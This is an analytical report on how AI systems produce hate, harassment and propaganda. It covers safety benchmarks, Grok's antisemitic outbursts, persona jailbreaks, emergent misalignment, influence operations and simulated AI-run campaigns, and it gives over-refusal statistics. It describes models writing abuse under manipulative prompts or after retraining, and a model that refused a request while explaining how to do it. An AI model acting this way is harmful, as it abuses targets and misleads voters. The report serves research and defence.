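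| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severely harmful requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 95.8% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, unsafe responses fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while needless refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the ratio of harmless to harmful requests and how much damage each kind of mistake does. Astra is better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on both measures, so it is an improvement over that model regardless of these factors.

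OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as both older generations on every measure in its wider set of safety tests, and better on at least one. It also found Astra less likely to add excessive or judgemental warnings. For Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, OpenAI acknowledges that some high scores against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) may come from refusing too much.

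### Hate and harassment in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI found that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in all of its safety tests. Astra's weakest result on hate compared with its predecessor was for requests that combine text and images, where it scored slightly lower. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

OpenAI bases its main safety test on difficult conversations from real use, chosen because its existing models were not yet handling them well. It introduced this test because models had achieved near-perfect scores on an easier one. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". For example, if one conversation in 10,000 were as hard as those in the test, and a model failed 10% of these but only one in a million of the rest, it would fail about 11 times in a million conversations. Its error rate would be about 0.001% in ordinary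 use, compared with 10% on the test.

Choosing prompts in this way also makes newer models look better than older ones. Other models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier versions of GPT. On requests about severe violence, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 48.3% of them and Astra 98.3%. Some of that gap exists because the prompts were developed against older models. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist one attacker's style, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training.

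In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with extra safeguards, but these target fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so its handling of hateful requests should be similar. The safety instructions Anthropic gives the model on its own website improved the results, but companies that build products on the model without such instructions would not get that benefit.

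These findings cover many kinds of harmful request, so they are only indirect evidence about hate. They also can't be used to tell whether Astra or Mythos 5.1 is less likely to write abuse, because each company chose its own prompts and judged replies by its own rules. OpenAI advises against comparing scores even between its own system cards, because its policies, graders and test prompts change. In *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Astra had saturated every category except gore, which belongs to OpenAI's tests for users under 18. Those tests have no separate category for hate or harassment.

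Both companies released newer models in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on the 17th.

### AILuminate

AILuminate is an outside test that applies the same rules to every company, which avoids the problem of comparing system cards. It covers hate and 11 other hazards, including violent crime, defamation and privacy. According to the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and research institutions, the test concentrates on activities that are illegal in most countries. Hate fits that description less well than violent crime does, because American law protects much hateful speech.

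For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test, so developers cannot train their models on the official prompts. Specialised judge models classify each reply by whether it breaks the written standard. According to OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, testers can run either a bare model or a complete product with its filters. Which one they test matters when comparing results with OpenAI's, because OpenAI switches off its outer safeguards for its main safety tests.

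MLCommons converts the results into safety grades, as it explains in *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, and LatticeFlow AI's *MLCommons / AILuminate* describes the scale as having five points. The top grade, Excellent, requires a system to break the rules in fewer than 0.1% of its replies. The other grades compare it with a reference built from small open models. If the reference broke the rules on 2% of the 12,000 private prompts, the boundaries would be as follows:

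| Grade | Compared with the reference | Replies that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit of 0.1% | Fewer than 12 |
| Very good | Less than half as many | 12 to 119 |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times as many | More than 720 |

When MLCommons published its first grades in December 2024, no system earned Excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was graded Very good, GPT-4o Good, and OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, Poor. Several generations of models have since replaced all three. Because four of the five grades depend on how a system compares with the reference, a system graded Good may still break the rules fairly often if the reference does.

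Translation is another difficulty, because machine-translated insults can miss what offends people in a particular country. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes how the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with journalists, social workers and psychologists to write 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate.

An overall grade can also hide a weakness on a single hazard. If the 12,000 private prompts are spread evenly, about 1,000 of them concern hate. A system that breaks the rules on 0.2% of such requests, twice the limit for Excellent, would have a 14% chance of answering all 1,000 without a failure.

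## How toxic text is produced in volume

People can ask a model to write abuse, or retrain one until hostility is its normal style. An assistant that rarely writes abuse can also spread a great deal of it if a faulty update reaches all its users at once. The best-documented faulty update affected Grok in July 2025. Anyone on the social network X can tag Grok in a conversation, and it replies publicly, so other users can see its failures.

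### Grok in July 2025

*Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an earlier incident in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball or taxes. Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review.

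On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the weekend, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The Forward reports that on Sunday, Grok generated text blaming "Jewish executives" for "forced diversity" and saying they dominated Hollywood studios.

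The worst posts came on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok picked out the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and wrote a detailed rape fantasy about a real person. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it further. Sixteen members of Congress wrote in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. Grok's text replies stopped that afternoon, and xAI removed the instruction from the weekend.

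xAI apologised late on Friday and said that old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The company described the fault as independent of the underlying language model and said it had lasted 16 hours, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions that xAI blamed. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI found that the instruction about tone made Grok follow earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones. Each hateful reply could then become context for the next.

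This explanation fits the timing of the worst posts. The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. Sixteen hours later was about 6 pm Eastern time on Tuesday, around when Grok's account began calling its posts an error.

But the explanation is incomplete. Grok made its remarks about Jewish executives the day before the update. None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so the hateful content must have come from users' posts, the training text or both. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the fault had nothing to do with the model.

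On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting Turkey's founder, its president and religious values, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). xAI launched Grok 4 the same day, as planned. *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (Swindle, 2025) reports that the European Commission called the company to a meeting on 15 July, around the time the American military signed a deal with xAI. The members of Congress asked xAI whether its pre-release tests had shown any sign of antisemitism. Even good test results would have been of limited use, because a few new lines in the prompt can change how a tested model behaves.

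### Abuse on request

In 2023, people who wanted a model to be abusive could often make it so with a short description of a character to play. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, used the system prompt to make ChatGPT speak as each of 90 personas, including politicians, athletes and "a bad person". They asked it for something negative about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. The study covered just over 500,000 outputs, including responses to a second set of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

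| Persona | Average toxicity score | Chance of answering a request for toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The study is best known for finding that a persona could make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic. That figure understates the change because it covers only the requests ChatGPT answered, and ChatGPT answered far more requests when given a nasty persona. But most of the requests asked for something negative, and the researchers kept the highest of five Perspective scores for each subject. The results therefore describe what a determined user could get from the ChatGPT of March 2023, which OpenAI has since replaced many times.

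More recent models differ widely in how they respond to such requests. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six models for *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). The ADL gave higher scores to models that refused antisemitic requests and explained why. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. The test also covered anti-Zionist statements, and people disagree about which of those are hateful, so the exact scores depend partly on the ADL's view.

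In March 2026 users got abuse from Grok by asking for "vulgar" posts. Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, describes a Sky News analysis that found profane, racist replies about Islam and Hinduism. Reason (2026), which criticised the British government's response as censorship, quotes two requests about football. Grok answered one by falsely blaming Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a crush that killed 97 of them, and the other by accusing the footballer Diogo Jota of murdering his brother, who had died with him in a car crash. An executive from X told a parliamentary committee that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating, according to Vibe 107.6's *Elon Musk's X grilled over appalling and offensive Grok posts on Hillsborough*.

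### How much of it reaches platforms

These incidents do not show how common AI-written abuse is. The best available measurement is in *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and early October 2025. The classifier Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three people read every flagged reply to see what had led to it. Usually a user had asked Grok to play a character or had sworn at it, and Grok had answered in kind.

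Detoxify found no threats or attacks on anyone's identity, although the period includes the day Grok praised Hitler. One likely reason is that xAI had deleted many of the worst posts before anyone could collect them. Another is that the remark about a surname is the kind of coded hate that classifiers tend to miss. Because of the deletions, Migliarini and colleagues call their figure of 0.09% a conservative lower bound. However, some of the flagged replies were merely rude, such as a translation of a message of sympathy into the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added swearing. The true rate of abuse could therefore be higher or lower.

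The study also covers only Grok's own account, which is known to be a machine. Researchers have no reliable way to tell whether an insult posted under a human name was copied from a chatbot. *HateBench* (2025) tested hate-speech detectors on text that researchers had generated with language models. The detectors generally worked, but less well on text from newer models. This kind of test shows whether a platform could catch AI-written hate speech, but doesn't measure how much of it exists.

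The evidence of mass production is much stronger for pictures than for text. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users had Grok alter photographs of real people in late 2025 and early 2026, and that at least 23,000 of the resulting pictures were sexual abuse images of children. The European Union's ban on tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026. The Grok case shows that many people will use a public chatbot for abuse when it is easy, but they may not do the same with text, because anyone could already write abusive text without a chatbot.

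### Models retrained to be hostile

A user who asks a model for abusive text has to get past any safety training the developer gave it. Someone who can download the model can retrain it instead. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, retrained an open model on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism. He named the model GPT-4chan and had bots post its output on the same board, where they wrote about 15,000 posts in a day. Some users became suspicious, partly because the bots posted so often, while others thought they were people. The site that hosted the model later blocked downloads, but people who already had copies could still use them.

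GPT-4chan shows that one person could produce hateful text faster than anyone could type it, even with a model from 2022. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the board was already full of similar posts and Kilcher did not measure how the extra ones affected readers.

Retraining can also make a model hostile even when the training examples contain no abuse. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they retrained GPT-4o on a narrow kind of bad behaviour in programming, it gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a set of selected questions were hostile, while the original model gave no hostile answers to them. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

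Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions draw much worse answers than others after retraining, and that a model's internal activity on a question before retraining helps predict how bad its answer will be. A company that adapts a model for one job should therefore test it on unrelated questions too. It should not rely only on a toxicity classifier, which may miss hostile answers that are politely worded.

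People who study AI built GPT-4chan and demonstrated emergent misalignment. Their work shows that retraining can produce hostile models, but not that harassers retrain models. The requests for "vulgar" posts suggest that many harassers would not need to.

### What volume does to the target

Suppose someone wants to send another person 300 abusive messages. Identical copies are easy to filter, and the target can see that they come from one source. Writing 300 different messages by hand, at two minutes each, takes ten hours. A model can write them in minutes, in different voices and with details from the target's public posts about work or family.

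When a harasser sends 300 messages, each from a different account, the target has reason to believe that hundreds of people are angry, and may stop speaking in public or fear an attack at home. Blocking an account removes only one message. A moderator who reviews the accounts separately may see only one rude remark from each, which might not break any rule. Even a filter that catches 95% of the messages lets about 15 through. But the harasser needs 300 accounts, and platforms try to stop anyone from opening that many.

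This reasoning is plausible, but none of the studies described here measured how such a campaign affects a person or showed how often one person poses as a crowd this way.

Models that can operate a computer could also do tasks beyond writing the text, such as collecting information about the target and posting the messages. Anthropic tests this with 112 harmful tasks that cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, the creation and distribution of harmful content, and scaled abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 96 of them (85.71%) and Claude Opus 5 refused 105 (93.75%). Mythos 5 had the same refusal rate as Mythos 5.1, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%.

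With only 112 tasks, a gap of nine could just barely be due to chance. It is probably real, because a separate Anthropic audit also found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic ran the tasks without the extra safeguards in its products, so users may see more refusals. It does not report results for the three areas separately, so the test cannot show how often either model would help with a harassment campaign. Either model may also fail at tasks it does not refuse.

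### Whether writing was ever the obstacle

A sceptic can argue that the effort of writing never limited abuse, since typing an insult takes seconds and a hostile crowd will write its own. On this view, the amount of abuse depends on how many people want to send it and whether platforms let them. The history of X supports this view. After Musk bought the platform in 2022, he reinstated the accounts of white supremacists and cut much of the safety staff. Michigan Public reports that antisemitic hate speech surged in the following months, well before Grok existed. In October 2026 the British regulator Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled illegal hate, despite faster moderation, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

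More text does not necessarily provoke more people, either. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversations. But the sceptic's argument is stronger for short insults than for long, personal messages, which used to take time and some knowledge of the target, or for abuse in a language the harasser cannot write.

Language models can also help the targets of abuse. Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho (2025), in *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models*, describe them as tools for both generating and detecting abuse. Even Grok may calm some arguments. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites research in which corrections of misinformation drew fewer personal attacks when they involved Grok than when people made them directly, though the two kinds of correction may have arisen in different sorts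 of argument.

Detection is especially useful in private messages, which moderators rarely see. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) used language models on about 80,000 Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. The models identified harassment from the context of each conversation and drafted replies to it. Evaluators rated the drafts as more helpful than the adolescents' own replies, particularly for emotional support and calming the situation. Nobody sent the drafts to harassers, so the study did not test whether they would stop the harassment.

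## How false content is mass-produced on purpose

A propagandist needs an audience that doesn't know who is addressing it. Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) forecast how language models would change propaganda in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. The team came from OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and drew on a workshop of 30 experts.

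They sorted their forecasts by actors, behaviour and content, a scheme disinformation researchers already used. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. They also expected larger campaigns, cheaper versions of familiar tactics, and new tactics such as chatbots that talk to targets one at a time. Finally, they expected the content to become more persuasive and harder to trace to a campaign.

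### What a text generator changes

Until recently, propagandists who wanted an opinion to look popular often posted the same message from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* notes that such campaigns were part of #StopTheSteal, the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 American election. Investigators often find these networks by their identical wording. A language model removes that clue by rewording each message, just as it helps spammers get past filters.

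Longer texts have exposed propagandists too. Russian military intelligence ran a fake news outlet called the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists began to plagiarise each other. An editor at a publication that had received one of their articles noticed and started asking questions. Another Russian group hired real freelancers instead, and some of them looked into who was paying them. Goldstein and colleagues point out that with a model, propagandists need neither plagiarise nor hire freelancers.

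Translation matters because propagandists often target countries whose slang and politics they know poorly, and odd phrasing can expose them. Tailoring has mostly been too expensive. A campaign that wants a separate article for each combination of 50 regions, four age groups and five common worries needs 1,000 articles, which few human teams would write. Tailored articles may not persuade people better than a single good one, however. Conversation is the largest change in principle, because AI can answer a reader's objections, which a leaflet cannot do.

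An experiment suggests that officials had trouble spotting machine-written emails even in the GPT-3 period. Researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3. On some topics the legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often, and on others there was no detectable difference.

### The price of a post

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much a propagandist would save by using a language model to write posts. The wages, which ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, came from job advertisements and press reports about Russian "troll farms" between 2014 and 2022. Reported output ranged from about five to 25 short posts an hour. A human-written post costs an average of $0.44 across these ranges, while a 40-token post from a model costs about one cent.

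Few campaigns in 2023 could publish a model's output unread, so Musser mainly considered a team in which a person reviews each draft. If w is the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α how many times faster reviewing is than writing, c the model's cost per draft and p the share of drafts that are usable, then

cost per usable post = (w/(αL) + c) / p

Musser let α vary between 2 and 10. The second row below uses α = 5 and assumes that 75% of drafts are usable.

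| Method | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes every post | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| A model writes and a person reviews | $0.13 | $1.3 million |
| A model writes and nobody reviews | $0.01 | $0.1 million |

The $3.1 million saving in the second row is close to Musser's average from 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. On average, a model starts saving money when about 25% of its drafts are usable. Ten million posts is realistic for a state. Twitter's incomplete disclosures for 2018 to 2021 imply that operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia each produced about 17 million fake posts.

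Most of the remaining cost in the second row is the reviewer's time. Models have become much more reliable since 2023, but even if every draft were usable, reviewing would keep the cost at about ten cents. A propagandist who doesn't mind a few embarrassing posts can save more by dropping the reviewer.

The estimate leaves out the fake accounts and the work of finding an audience, and Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than writing for it. Figures in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* suggest the same. At its height during the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week with a team of 400. Even at five posts an hour, 400 people would write 80,000 in a 40-hour week. Either the count omits much of what they wrote,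 or they spent most of their time on other things, in which case cheap text would have saved the agency much less than the table implies.

Musser also asked whether developers could deter propagandists by monitoring for misuse and closing the accounts responsible. If the only alternative is writing by hand, effective monitoring could raise the cost of 10 million posts by up to about $3.5 million. But if propagandists can download an open model that performs 90% as well, the increase falls below $250,000, because they will switch if the monitoring is too troublesome.

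### A propaganda site before and after

The best evidence from a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 22,889 articles the site had published since April 2023, which were collected before the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site that December.

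Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American far-right site. After that date, it took most of its stories from Fox News and Russian state media and had a model rewrite them. The operators carelessly left some of the model's notes in the published text. In one, the model wrote that the article "favors Republicans and Trump" and portrayed Democrats negatively, and in another it named GPT-3 as the writer. Other notes contained importance scores for source articles, so the operators were probably also using AI to choose stories.

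After the site switched to the model, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that something else, such as staffing, changed at the same time. Lower writing costs do not fully explain the increase, because the site had previously copied its articles, which cost almost nothing. The model's more obvious contribution was original wording, which let the operators use mainstream sources and add the slant they wanted.

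The study also found that the site covered a wider range of topics. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but the researchers averaged it over individual articles, so it mainly reflects how many topics a typical article mixes. A site with one article on each of 28 separate subjects would score zero. The change of sources is better evidence of breadth. In a survey of 880 Americans, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

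The rewritten articles probably made the site look like a working newspaper. Its operators used it to plant over a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one that accused President Zelensky of buying luxury yachts. Its spread depended on how carefully the story was made and on people's willingness to share it, and the 2.4-fold increase in ordinary articles doesn't measure either. After the site was exposed, near-identical sites appeared under the names of other American cities.

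### Content farms

Most people who fill websites with AI-written news want advertising money. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages as of 17 March 2026. These sites tend to have bland names, such as Times Business News, and publish dozens of articles a day. The list includes only sites that publish a substantial amount of AI-written text without significant human oversight, look like ordinary journalism and don't clearly disclose that AI produced the text. Their articles can be true, but nobody has checked them, and the sites are often the first to publish false claims about companies, politicians and health.

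*Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) gave the total as 1,121 sites in November 2024, which implies average growth of about 120 a month up to March 2026. By then NewsGuard, which maintains the list, put the growth at 300 to 500 a month. Some of that acceleration may come from better detection, because NewsGuard had begun to use software to find candidate sites, which its analysts then check.

The total depends heavily on who is counting. A separate search, described in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. Neither count measures how many people read the sites. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* reports that a long-running Kremlin campaign used AI to create fake news sites but did not reach a significant number of readers.

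Some operators start with a site that already has readers. Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought struggling news sites and turned them into AI content mills. The company stopped publishing in September, at least temporarily. Fake outlets can also reach people through chatbots. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT was picking up sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races.

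### What developers have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on customers they have banned for misuse. OpenAI grades influence operations on a six-step scale that runs from posts that stay within one community on one platform to campaigns that provoke a political response or violence. None of the five operations in its first such report, in May 2024, got past the second step.

OpenAI's report of June 2025 described ten cases of misuse, including several influence operations. One, probably from China, used ChatGPT to write both short political posts and the replies to them, to make it look as though people were discussing the posts. Its operators also had ChatGPT draft performance reviews of their work. A marketing company in the Philippines generated large numbers of comments in support of President Marcos. A Russian operation aimed at Germany's 2025 election had a Telegram channel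 with fewer than 2,000 subscribers and an X account with about 27,000 followers. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, said that these operations did not generally get more engagement because they used AI.

Anthropic reported a more automated case in April 2025. A commercial service had used Claude to run about 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for clients with different political aims. The service used Claude to write comments and to decide when each account should comment, share or like a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

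In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, so the campaign was still labour-intensive even with AI.

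These reports are useful because developers can see what their customers typed, which social media companies cannot, but they are a poor guide to the total amount of AI-written propaganda. A developer sees only its own customers and catches only some of the propagandists among them, and nobody can monitor an open model running on a propagandist's own computer. Developers also look better if the operations they report had little effect, though outside researchers can check some of the low follower counts. Outsiders can also find campaigns that use AI-made video. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, NewsGuard's *Reports* identified 34 TikTok accounts that posted AI content attacking Péter Magyar, the main challenger to Viktor Orbán.

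### Which forecasts came true

| Forecast from 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More, and more varied, propagandists | Thousands of content farms, but most of them want advertising money, and many known campaigns have state links | Partly true |
| A larger role for hired firms | The Philippine marketing company and the service that used Claude | True in these cases; overall share unknown |
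| Larger campaigns | DC Weekly's output grew 2.4-fold | True, though AI may not be the only cause |
| Cheaper versions of old tactics | AI-written comments, replies and translations | True |
| New tactics, such as personal chats | Software that chooses each account's actions | Partly true; little sign of long private conversations |
| More persuasive messages | DC Weekly's articles were about as persuasive as before | Not shown |
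| Campaigns harder to discover | No copied sentences, but leaked notes and developers' records | Mixed |

The last forecast failed, although Goldstein and colleagues were right that original wording would defeat searches for copied text. A propagandist who uses a commercial model gives its developer a record of the work, and the Chinese operators' performance reviews revealed more than any repeated sentence would have.

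### Groups of AI agents

In each of these cases, people still set up the accounts and directed the campaign. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in January 2026) argues that groups of cooperating AI agents, which it calls swarms, could take over much of that work.

In older bot networks, a person writes a message and the bots repeat it. When a platform blocks them, the person has to think of something else. In a swarm of AI agents, each agent would have a lasting identity and remember earlier conversations. It would join a community, imitate how its members talk and respond to them individually. The agents would also compare results and adopt whatever worked, so the campaign could change course without waiting for a person.

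Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, and a swarm of AI agents could pose as those others. A reader who sees the same opinion from 20 people in three communities has some reason to take it seriously, but not if one operator controls all 20 accounts. The swarm would also be harder to detect, because its agents wouldn't repeat sentences or post on a common schedule.

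The argument extrapolates from things that models can already do separately, and the paper acknowledges that the outcome "is not predetermined". A swarm would still need accounts, which platforms can make hard to get. Agents that run on the same model may also share patterns of style and reasoning that a detector could learn. If the agents pursue a common goal, their posts have to support it, and investigators can look for that shared aim even when every post is different.

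The available reports do not show agents that organised a campaign among themselves or improved it without human direction. The closest documented case is the commercial service that used Claude. It had persistent characters and made some decisions automatically, but a central program directed the characters for paying clients.

### Simulated campaigns

Developers can test whether a model could run such a campaign without exposing the public to one. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines two levels of this ability. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long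 period without their noticing.

The test puts the model in charge of a campaign lasting several weeks on invented social media platforms. The model can open accounts, publish posts and check how they perform, while the simulation bans accounts and limits posting, as real platforms do. In one scenario the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between groups in a country. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reported the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level. It used versions of its models with reduced safety training, because the normal versions refuse the task.

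| Model, with reduced safety training | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test is close to saturated and Claude simulated the targets. Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their beliefs stay changed, and nobody knows if a Claude model is easier or harder to persuade than a person.

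Both reasons are sound, but the result still isn't reassuring. Mythos 5.1 did nearly everything the test required, including keeping the campaign going after bans. The missing evidence is about persuasion, so Mythos 5.1 looks much closer to meeting the operational half of the definition. The margin is also narrower than Anthropic's wording suggests. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 "remained well below" the ability to run an autonomous operation, yet Opus 5 scored only 2.5 points lower than Mythos 5.1 in the second scenario.

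Anthropic separately tests whether its released models will help with election abuse. Mythos 5.1 responded safely to 299 of 300 single requests that broke Anthropic's rules, and it refused none of 300 legitimate requests. In longer conversations, where a user can rephrase a request or build up to it, about 90% of its responses were appropriate. In one conversation, a user kept asking for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 refused each time but, while refusing, described how someone could put such a list together.

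The near-perfect score and the Tier 2 result are compatible because the first measures what the released model will do and the second measures what it could do without its safety training. Refusals protect the public only while propagandists have to use a model that refuses. They are also less effective against someone who splits a campaign into ordinary-looking tasks, because a model may find nothing to refuse in a request to translate a comment or, as in the Takaichi case, edit a progress report.

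## Whether mass-produced falsehood changes what people believe

The argument that cheap text generation harms the public has four steps: propagandists make more false text, people see it, they believe it, and they act on it. DC Weekly's higher output and the thousands of content farms support the first step. The harm depends on the rates at the other three steps multiplied together, so a low rate at any one of them limits it. If a false article reaches 1% of voters, persuades 5% of them and changes the votes of 10% of those persuaded, it changes five votes in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1). Ten times as many articles would change ten times as many votes only if they reached ten times as many readers.

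Most of the research is about belief, because researchers can pay people to read something and then ask what they think.

### Experiments with articles and conversations

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, tested GPT-3 against real propaganda from Russian and Iranian campaigns. They had the model write articles that made the same claims as six originals, for instance that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Among the 8,221 Americans in the study, average agreement with a claim was 24% without reading an article about it, 44% after reading GPT-3's version and 47% after reading the original. When a person edited the prompts and threw out weak articles, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the originals or more so, according to the team's policy brief. The participants answered straight after reading, so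 some may have been repeating what they had just learned about an unfamiliar subject.

Better models have not made single political messages much more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared 720 messages by 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 people. Messages from the leading models of the time were only slightly more persuasive than those from far smaller ones.

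Conversations with AI appear to be more persuasive than single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for it in a chat. A chat with GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and a chat with GPT-4.5 shifted it 52% more. However, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes research in which chats did no better than one generic message. The difference in the British study was only about three points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

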